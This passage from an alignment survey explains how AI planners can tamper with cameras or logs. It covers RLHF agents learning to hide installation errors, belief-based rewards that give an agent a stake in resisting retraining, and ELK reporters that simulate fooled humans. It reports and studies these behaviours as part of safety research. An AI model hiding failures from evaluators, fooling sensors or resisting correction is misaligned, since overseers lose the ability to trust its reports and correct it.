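[E⁺(π′) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π′)] > 0.

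At least one bracket must be positive. If the bracket with the overestimation errors is positive, π′ shows deceptive inflation, and if the bracket with the underestimation errors is positive, π′ shows overjustification.

The looping plan in the vault is a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose a safe diamond is worth 1 and a lost one 0. Suppose also that the owner believes the diamond is 99.2% likely to be safe when the video is normal, and treats an abnormal video as a loss. The looping plan then has an average overestimation error of about 0.69. A guarding plan has an error of zero, because the diamond is there whenever the video is normal.

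Lang and colleagues also work through an example in which an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The human sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation 10, while a failed installation costs 5. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, and the human dislikes a hidden failure by a further r points. If the log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability that the human assigns to a hidden failure. When CUDA is worth attempting, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors if

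p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

When r = 5, the agent hides errors unless the human is at least 50% sure that an incomplete log conceals a failure. When r = 1, the threshold is about 83%.

Making the human more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If CUDA is unlikely to install successfully, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. But a sufficiently suspicious human will interpret the resulting log as a hidden failure, so RLHF produces overjustification: the agent learns to attempt the CUDA installation openly, even though stopping would be better.

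In another example, no level of trust leads to the right behaviour. After installing Python, the agent can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. It gains 5 points if this succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which the human would rather not read. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and the detailed log carries a 1-point penalty, the agent skips the installation when the human's trust that a silent log means success is above 30%, and produces the detailed log when it is below 30%. The agent never chooses the quiet installation that the human wants, because skipping looks just as good as succeeding and has no risk of a visible error.

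Lang and colleagues trained policies in both of these small environments with a simulated human. In the CUDA example, behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the predictions in all but four cases. These experiments check the calculations, but not what real evaluators believe when they see a silent log. Lang and colleagues also model people as calculating expected values over complete histories, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

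Misleading observations and bad choices do not always go together. In one example, RLHF passes over the best action because it looks the same as a terrible one, and selects an action that is better than it looks. In another, the selected action looks better than it is but is still the best available. Detecting misleading observations would therefore not be enough to identify the best action.

### When hiding information serves the human

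*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that forbidding an AI from taking any action that leaves people less informed would sometimes hurt them. The paper studies games in which a human and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and each may see things the other does not.

An action *interferes* with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the state, for example by deleting entries from a list.

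Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations already determine everything it observes, the pair can behave optimally without the assistant interfering. In one of their examples, CUDA installs successfully half the time on a machine with logging turned off. The human can then run an experiment that gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should not run it, since the expected result is −0.5. If the assistant turns logging on, the human can run the experiment only when it will work, for an expected gain of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals errors, whereas the RLHF agent in the CUDA example of Lang and colleagues hides them because it maximises the value the human believes was achieved rather than the actual value.

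Interfering with the human's observations can be useful when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it has no other way to tell the human, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference. In any game where the assistant can message the human freely and without limit, at least one optimal pair avoids interference, but Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

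Whether the shorter list contains less information depends on what the human knows. Someone who thinks the assistant may have deleted versions at random learns less from it than from the full list, but someone who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions learns which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, assuming that the human knows that policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense.

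An assistant can again need to tamper with what the human observes if the human does not behave optimally. Suppose it wants to know whether someone prefers computers built around graphics chips or around ordinary processors, so that it can serve them better later. If only ordinary processors are available, it can deceive the person by disguising one as the graphics option and seeing which they pick. The assistant does not need to do this if it and the person can send each other messages.

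Interference can also help people who make mistakes. In another example, one of two command settings is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. In the model, people choose the better option more reliably when the expected difference is larger. When the reliability parameter β is 1, readers of the summary earn about 3.93 points on average and readers of the manual about 3.86. The summary's readers do better because the manual's readers often choose wrongly when they learn that only one point is at stake.

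In a simulation with five products and no human participants, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products from the simulated human always lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information. The more private information the assistant had, the more products it was worth hiding. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which effectively made the choice for the human.

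All these benefits depend on the assistant sharing the human's goal. A planner that maximises approval of footage has a different goal, so these results give no reason to think its tampering would help anyone. The results also show that the amount of hidden information is a poor measure of harm, because removing incompatible software from a list can help the user even though it hides information, as removing a thief from a video does.

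### Correcting for what the judge does not see

An owner who knew exactly how the system behaves could correct for tampering. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the human knows the policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about both. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can hold accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes, though the interference makes them less certain. In the vault, an owner who knew that the plan loops the feed would put the chance of a safe diamond at 30% whatever the video showed. This does not contradict the indistinguishability result, because the rating now depends on the plan as well as the footage, but it does require the owner to understand the plan.

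A more modest idea is to leave the human's beliefs as they are and interpret the feedback correctly. If the owner approves a looped video because they think the diamond is there, the algorithm can count this as approval of a safe diamond. Lang and colleagues analyse how much an algorithm can learn if it knows what the human believes after each observation. They write these beliefs as a matrix B, which converts the returns of state sequences into the expected returns of observations. Two return functions that differ by some G′ with B · G′ = 0 lead to the same feedback, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them. The set of such differences that a reward function could produce is the *ambiguity*.

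In the vault, suppose the value of the owner's approval of a normal video is 0.9924. The algorithm learns only that

0.9924 × (value of a safe diamond) + 0.0076 × (value of a theft behind a looped feed) = 0.9924.

The values 1 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and about 130. A system that settled on 0 and 130 would try to have the diamond stolen behind a looped feed. The algorithm can resolve this ambiguity if it knows that the owner cares only about whether the diamond is safe, not how it is stolen. It can then infer the value of a lost diamond from footage of an open theft and use the equation to calculate the value of a safe one.

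In the software examples, the ambiguity likewise vanishes for NumPy but not for CUDA, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It led to the optimal policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. Small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the human's values if no ambiguity remains, but if some does, a return function that fits all the feedback can produce even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

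Because people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how far a behaviour involves a safe diamond. The human's values are a weighted sum of these features. The ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the human's beliefs, across all observations, can reproduce every combination of features that is possible in the environment. They also show that the algorithm can use a richer belief model in place of the human's exact one, provided that the richer model can represent everything the exact one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

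These corrections give a better estimate of what the human values, but to use it, the system still has to evaluate what a plan does to the diamond. Lang and colleagues assume that the learning system has access to the full state. In the vault, the planner has at most its predictor's representation of the state, and a score based only on the footage does not use even that representation.

Another way to supply the missing information is to let a monitor examine everything the agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first restates the result of Lang and colleagues as a bound. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation overrates it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as it loses in true return. The paper then adds a monitor that reads the agent's full record and either accuses it of a specific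 deception or reports finding none. A separate verifier checks this report and gives the monitor +c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −c for anything else. The agent's payoff is its ordinary rating minus λ times the monitor's score.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, in every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive. The proof assumes that an honest optimal policy exists and that the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent gains from it. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier if its average error on any report stays below c/2 and the penalty meets a similar condition. The limit is c/2 because a correct report scores at least c more than an incorrect one, so smaller errors can't reverse their order.

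Li and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, search and simulated shopping tasks. Their method reduced deception in the role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it still helped when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. But in these tasks, the agent's record is mostly text that another model can read and check. The vault's owner has a long list of actuator commands and a video, which might not reveal that the diamond is gone.

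## Scoring predicted states instead of observations

A score based on footage can't distinguish a plan that guards the diamond from one that tampers with the camera, so the most direct remedy is to score the predicted state of the diamond after a plan instead of the predicted footage.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Bill Hibbard proposed scoring predicted states in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to the delusion box. He got the idea partly from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged how happy they were from that belief.

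Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It begins by inferring a model of the environment from its history h of actions and observations. The candidate models are programs that may include random choices, and the agent picks the one that best explains the history:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, given the actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2^(−length of q), so each extra bit of program length halves it. Call the winning program q₀. The agent then computes utility from the internal states of q₀. Since the history usually leaves some doubt about those states, the agent averages over every possible sequence z of them:

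u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

If a safe diamond is worth 1 and a lost one 0, this sum is the probability that the diamond is safe. In the vault with 1,000 plans, the looping plan had a 99% chance of a normal video but only a 30% chance of a safe diamond. Its score falls from 0.99 to 0.30, while a guarding plan still scores at least 0.90. An agent with an accurate model would therefore guard the diamond.

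Hibbard works through two small examples. In the simpler one, the environment has three true-or-false variables. One of them, s, takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same, and the other two determine when it changes. The agent sees s through an observation o and tries to predict the next value of s. It also has a delusion box, which lets it flip a switch and make o show any value it chooses. During a long training phase, the agent can discover that o and s are different things. If it overrides o for a step or two and then stops, o returns to its earlier value, so something else must have stored that value.

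If utility depended on o, the agent could turn on the override, show itself whatever it had guessed, and score 1 at every step. If utility depends on s, the agent does better to watch s. It then guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining step, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the override on cannot see s and averages 0.5.

The agent only needs to look once in each four-step cycle, so using the box in between would neither help nor hurt it. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations and places no value on keeping them. In his other example, the environment has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its usual sequence. Utility depends on a variable that the agent never sees and has to infer from two others, and the agent keeps watching because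 its inferences would otherwise go out of date.

Hibbard says that he demonstrates the approach by examples and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. He also notes that the designers have to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and hope that something in the model will match it. In his examples, a phrase such as "the environment variable that is observed" matches exactly one variable. For realistic cases, he assumes that a matching algorithm exists. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning until something does.

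### Following the arrows to the reward

Everitt and colleagues treat the idea more generally using *causal influence diagrams*, which show what an agent can influence and what it is rewarded for. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

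An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. It can therefore have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a utility. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow allows for an effect without guaranteeing one.

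Another rule is that if every chain from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Such an agent might clean a camera lens but would have no reason to tape a picture over it.

For an agent whose reward depends directly on what the camera records, the troublesome chain is

action → relationship between world and camera → observation → reward.

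Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid of tiles containing rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of a goal area. By visiting a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a little picture taped to part of the lens, which then follows it around. It gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area. (If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.)

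An agent might also increase its reward by rewriting the reward function's code. Current-RF optimization, described earlier, prevents this by scoring every simulated future with today's reward function. *Stable Pointers to Value II* says this kind of design gets around the "easy" wireheading problem, where wireheading means an agent's interference with its own reward. But the agent can still fool the camera without changing the code. If it holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, the reward function will return a high number, as designed.

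Everitt and colleagues point out that the same trick is harder to apply to the camera, where it would mean asking what today's camera, with nothing in front of it, would record in the future state. A planner can run a reward function on any simulated input because the function takes a string of bits. The relationship between the world and the camera takes a state of the world as its input, so a planner cannot query it in the same way.

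An agent has less incentive to tamper with the camera when it also needs the camera to navigate, because a spoofed view leaves it partly blind. Giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this deterrent, though it might otherwise seem prudent.

### What belief-based rewards remove

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for tampering with the reward function's inputs. One is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can withhold the reward if the agent departs in any way from a known good course. In the grid, it would give the reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and stops. A reward function of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who knew that policy could program the agent to follow it. To be useful, the function would have to detect that the task was finished,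 however the agent did it.

The other remedy, Hibbard's, is to compute the reward as R(B; Θ), where Θ specifies the reward function and B is the agent's *belief state*, a summary of everything in its history that helps it predict what comes next. B could be a list of probabilities for possible world states or the internal state of a neural network. It contains no information that the history lacks, so it does not make any new tasks possible to reward. Its advantage is that it condenses a long history into the information the agent plans with.

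Observations still affect the reward, because they affect beliefs. The diagram therefore still contains a chain from the agent's actions through the camera to the reward, and its shape alone does not rule out tampering. The incentive disappears because of how accurate beliefs respond to evidence. For any plan a,

Σ P(o | a) · P(safe | o, a) = P(safe | a).

The left side is the average belief that the diamond is safe after the agent has seen the footage. The right side is the probability that it is safe under the plan, before any footage arrives. If the reward is proportional to the belief, the agent can expect to gain only by making the diamond safer, not by changing what the camera shows. An agent that loops the feed takes this into account, so seeing normal video doesn't change its belief about the diamond.

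This depends on the form of the reward as well as on accurate beliefs. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent is at least 90% confident that the diamond is safe, and 0 otherwise. An agent that is already 92% confident gets a reward of 1 if it covers the camera, since its confidence stays at 92%. If it looks and the camera reveals the truth, its expected reward is only 0.92. A threshold can therefore bring back a reason to interfere with the camera, although an agent that starts below the threshold has a reason to look.

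Belief-based rewards also make it possible to tamper with the predictive model that produces the beliefs. One model might write 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another might reverse the order and write it as (0.1, 0.9). If the model switched order and the reward function did not, the agent would start working for the opposite outcome. An agent that takes such changes into account when it plans may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting further training.

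According to Claim 9 in the paper, an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if it disregards these changes and chooses each action as if its current model would guide all its later actions too. The claim assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning it affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Under these conditions, no chain of arrows leads from a later version of the model to the score the agent is maximising now.

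According to Everitt and colleagues, Claim 9 means that belief-based rewards solve the problem, but only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If the function misclassifies some belief states, the agent may be able to collect reward by getting into those states. Claim 9 helps here because the agent has no reason to meddle with its predictive model, so the relationship between world states and belief states remains stable and someone could in principle learn to interpret it.

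### Which part of the model means "diamond"?

A designer who wants to score the model's states has to say which of them count as the diamond being safe. Finding the parts of a learned model that correspond to human concepts is called *ontology identification*. Rewards based on observations avoid this step, because the format of a camera image stays the same however the agent's model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes this point but rejects the approach, because designers care about changes in the environment and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

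Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons a designer might not know how to score predicted states. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or may know that a diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four others, but not how the model represents them. If an arbitrary program predicts webcam data, people understand only its output, because the output has to match the webcam's format. Even if the program contained a model of the world accurate to the last atom, there would be no general rule for reading off the number of diamonds.

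Suppose a vault's predictor stores the contents of each position in space and nothing else. It can represent air, glass and carbon at a position, but it has no variable for the diamond. The designer writes the rule "the space above the original pedestal position contains carbon":

| What happens | Contents of that space | Rule's verdict | Has the owner still got the diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Carbon | Safe | Yes |
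| A thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera | Air | Lost | No |
| A thief replaces it with a glass copy | Glass | Lost | No |
| A thief replaces it with a cheaper diamond | Carbon | Safe | No |
| The system moves it to a fireproof safe during a fire | Air | Lost | Yes |

The rule improves on scoring the footage because it catches the screen and the glass copy, which can both produce the same footage as the real diamond. It gets the last two rows wrong because the owner cares about one particular lump of carbon, wherever it goes, and the model does not store which lump that is. The designer would have to trace the lump from one moment to the next and decide, for example, how much of it can chip off before it stops being the same diamond.

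A learned model would be harder to interpret than this one. Its codes would have no labels, so code 17 might mean carbon or anything that glitters under the vault's lights. After further training, the model might store positions relative to the camera instead of the room. The designer's unchanged rule would then apply to the wrong part of the vault.

de Blanc calls this kind of breakdown an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

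He proposes translating the goal automatically. The method looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and for another map going back. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as a direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method adjusts the maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

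de Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the map matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. The right end kept a value of 1 and everything else got 0, which is what most people would expect.

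He describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ones. In the vault, it would also tend to give an empty pedestal the value of a safe diamond when the camera shows an old recording, because it translates states partly by what the camera shows. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond present" and "pedestal empty", and the camera shows the truth in both. The agent then learns about a third state, in which the pedestal is empty but the camera shows a recording of the diamond. If φ assigns this state to "diamond present" with probability p, the mismatch in sensor readings is −log p, which is zero only when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The mismatch in readings therefore always favours translating the new state as "diamond present", though the way the states respond to actions could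 count against this, for example if someone can take the screen away.

Designers could instead fix the model's vocabulary in advance. Arbital describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, with a goal that measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This makes the goal easy to state, but our universe is not made of classical atoms. When the agent sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation available to it is a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

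A system would probably run into trouble long before it discovered new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it. Moving a goal to a new representation can also raise questions that didn't come up in the old one. For example, an agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, still counts as carbon.

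### Pointing at the diamond with examples

A designer who can't write down a rule might show the system examples. Taylor et al. (2016) discuss this approach for *environmental goals*, which are goals about the world rather than sensor readings. Suppose designers want a system to put food in a room. They place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and people label the readings from food as good and the others as bad. If the system could make an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich to the camera and the people, the training data would fit the goal of making such objects as well as the goal of providing food. Taylor et al. doubt that better sensors will keep solving this problem as systems become more capable. They would prefer a system that gives a low rating to fooling all the sensors at once, even if it could do so.

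Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* argues that the labels favour the wrong goal. In its example, one person puts objects on a pedestal, and another labels them by pressing a button whenever they see a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes, judgment and hand to each press. The designers want the system to learn the concept of a strawberry, but it can learn a concept from any point in the chain.

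Concepts closer to the button fit the data better. Suppose the second person labels 1,000 scenes and gets ten wrong, perhaps because a few plastic strawberries fooled them and they once hit the button by accident. "There is a strawberry on the pedestal" accounts for 990 labels, while "something makes the button go down" accounts for all 1,000. The second concept also covers real strawberries, because they cause people to press the button. A system that does not understand people can't form this concept, so it may learn the intended one and appear to work well. It can form the better-fitting concept later, when it is more capable.

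The system can't find out which concept people intended by experimenting either, because if it tries a convincing plastic strawberry, the person presses the button and the result supports the wrong concept. Arbital therefore suggests that the system could describe the possible meanings and ask which one people intended. It could also stay close to the examples and fetch the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another idea is to forbid the learned concept from referring to the person or the button, but a sufficiently complicated description of a strawberry's appearance can contain a hidden model of what fools people. Limiting how complicated the concept may become might prevent this, and the entry does not describe the problem as hopeless. Anyone who uses labelled examples to train a translation of the predictor's latent state faces the same difficulty.

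Arbital's *Environmental goals* outlines a small-scale way to study the problem. At first, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that it gets a reward only when there is an apricot on a plate. Later they allow more actions, some of which produce the reward more easily without an apricot. The agent passes if it uses the new actions to provide apricots more effectively. One approach is to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's inputs during the restricted phase and make that cause the goal.

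Another approach is to give the agent an extra signal whenever it earns a reward by cheating, then switch the signal off and see whether the agent still avoids new ways to cheat. In a remark on the page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, says he thinks this is easier to try but suspects it might only teach the agent not to interfere with the reward itself. If someone else tampered with the button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot than in one trained this way.

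### When the model's beliefs are wrong

Even if the designer finds the diamond in the model, the score still depends on the probability the model assigns to the diamond being safe. An agent knows about its own tampering because its actions are part of its history, but it may not know about anyone else's. Suppose a thief takes the diamond openly on 1% of nights and behind a looped feed on another 1%, and that the diamond is safe and the video normal on all other nights. After a normal-looking video, the agent should be 98/99, or about 99%, confident that the diamond is safe. That confidence is right on average, but on nights with a looped feed the agent gives an empty pedestal a score of 0.99. An agent with accurate beliefs still has a reason to stop thieves beforehand, because doing so raises the probability that the diamond is safe.

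Tampered data can do more lasting damage if the model learns from them. Suppose two programs explain the footage that follows a looping plan equally well. In one, the plan keeps the diamond in place. In the other, which is 10 bits longer, the plan loops a recording and the diamond is gone 70% of the time. Hibbard's prior favours the shorter program by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. An agent that adopts the single most probable program would give the looping plan the maximum score, even though it scores the predicted state of the diamond rather than the footage.

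Inspections could correct this. Suppose someone checks the pedestal after a looping plan and reports that it is empty. The shorter program gave this a probability of 0.1% and the longer one 70%, so the report favours the longer program by 700 to 1. This still leaves the shorter one ahead by about 1.5 to 1, so the agent would have to lose a second diamond before it favoured the longer one. The reports also have to reach the agent through some sensor, which a plan or a thief could tamper with.

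Model exploitation makes such errors more harmful. An agent that mispredicts footage can correct the error by replanning, but if the camera feed is looped, it may never see evidence that its prediction about the diamond was wrong.

Everitt and colleagues accept that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the state of the task only if some future observation could reveal that state. Their grid meets this condition because the agent sees the real diamonds at the start and can later clear the fakes from its view, so a model that tracks where the real diamonds are will predict better. They also suggest paying the reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task, to give it an incentive to seek out revealing observations. In the vault, this would help only if some available observation, such as touching the diamond, would differ after a theft.

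## Training the model to report what it predicts

Designers could train a network, called the *reporter*, to answer questions from the predictor's latent state, instead of searching the learned model by hand for whatever represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose that, before approving a plan, the owner should ask the reporter whether the predicted footage shows what is really happening in the room.

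*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter that never gives an answer the model clearly "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues also require that the model with the reporter added predict about as well as the original, run at a similar speed, and cost about the same to train. If honest answers made a system much more expensive, people would have a reason to build a cheaper one without them.

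The reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the predictor represents viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the reporter can say that there was miasma, because "miasma" is people's word for the real thing that makes illnesses cluster this way. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should not blame miasma, because the poisoning produces the same pattern only by coincidence.

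### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI system operates the vault, and people can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with a camera, but so clumsily that anyone can tell. People answer questions about these cases, and the designers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger system does things that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate the predictor's conclusions into words.

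To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. Its variables, or nodes, may range from broad ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to detailed ones, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the planned actions, calculates probabilities for the other nodes, and uses these to predict the later footage. The people who label the data have a different net, with nodes such as "where the diamond is". They infer the values of these nodes after seeing the actions and all the footage.

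Suppose a plan uses a looped recording to hide a theft, and the predictor's net has a node for the contents of each position in the building. After the theft, these nodes show air above the pedestal and a diamond in the robber's pack. The *direct translator* searches the nodes for the diamond, sets the human node to "inside a robber's pack", and answers that the diamond is gone.

The *human simulator* takes the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage, and computes what a person who saw them would believe. It doesn't use the position nodes. Suppose people think that a thief comes on 1% of nights and that one thief in 100 can fake the picture perfectly. When they see a normal picture, they put the odds against a theft at about 9,900 to 1, so the human simulator outputs "the diamond is safe".

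| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | Gone | Safe |

The training data contain only cases that people can label, and in those cases both reporters give the same answers. The labels therefore can't determine which reporter training produces. A 2026 impossibility theorem extends this argument. If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions adds no protection, because it also gives reassuring answers about a plan that fools people.

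Labelling errors further favour the human simulator. If a convincing fake deceives the labellers, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalised. Arbital's strawberry example shows this effect. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit it. Designers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, or train a critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They could also recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter in cases where the two candidates would disagree. If the direct translator needs only 10,000 examples, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat data quality as the lesser problem, since training could produce the human simulator even if every label were correct.

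A predictor that forecasts footage of people probably contains a good model of how people think, and a reporter could use that model to simulate them. But preventing this would not be enough, because the reporter could also learn its own model of human judgment.

### Labelling cases that would fool an observer

The two reporters would get different scores if the training data included correctly labelled cases that fool an observer. A trusted person could produce such data by operating the vault, trying to fool other people, and labelling the results.

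Suppose the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An equally knowledgeable observer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the case as tampering. The direct translator reports the tampering, but a reporter that imitates the observer misses it.

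However, a more thorough human simulator could check for all 100 vulnerabilities. The operator's trick uses only ideas that people have, so a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts can recognise it. It misses the trick only if the predictor does too, and then the direct translator gives the same wrong answer. The two reporters give different answers later, when a stronger system corrupts the camera's memory using some property of transistors that people don't know about, and only the direct translator reports the tampering.

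People might close this gap by learning more about the world with help from AI assistants. Proposals for making this help trustworthy include *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and *iterated amplification*, which breaks hard tasks into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants are honest. The operator can then use more sophisticated tricks and label them correctly, and a reporter limited to people's original knowledge gets those cases wrong.

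A reporter that simulates people *after* they have learned all this still gets a perfect score. Whether a plan could fool these better-informed people depends on how much it costs to teach them. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, while people learn from explanations and experiments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could cost much more to train. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would exceed the training budget, people will still lack some of its knowledge, and a plan that relies on what they don't know can fool them.

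A speculative method called *imitative generalization* instead uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them predict the footage best. An operator who adopted the resulting model could label cases that fool even the assisted people. But the best model for predicting footage may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who used it could predict the camera's picture but would not know how to answer a question about the diamond, which is the ontology identification problem again.

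Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine that aliens give us the program that simulates our universe, along with the software that turns it into video. Discovering the program through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Once people had it, they might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right answer might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues want an account of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might receive, which they do not have. If people search only for a correspondence that gives plausible answers, they may end up with a human simulator again.

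### Penalising how the reporter computes its answers

If two reporters give the same answers in training, designers can still prefer one because of how it works. They choose the reporter with the lowest value of

error on the training questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the errors are equal, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins.

One option is to penalise *complexity*. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary that links human concepts to parts of the predictor. Although the dictionary looks simpler, it may not be, because its length depends on the predictor and the human model's does not. In the Game of Life example, people know a glider only as a count of five that moves diagonally, but the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object that people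 recognise. Doubling the number of cells in an object roughly doubles the length of its dictionary entry, while the rules people use to predict the object grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator can be the simpler reporter.

A penalty on *computation time* seems more promising. The human simulator must compute what a person would infer from the footage, even to answer a single question, while the direct translator can use inferences that the predictor has already made. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, even looking up an answer may require reading a great many of them, and the human simulator's task may be fairly easy for the questions used in training. Some inferences about the world are extremely hard, such as recovering the text of an encrypted message, but both reporters could fail to answer a question about the message, in which case neither would have an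 advantage. Christiano and colleagues think that a cleverly chosen dataset might still give the direct translator a large enough advantage in speed, but they leave this open.

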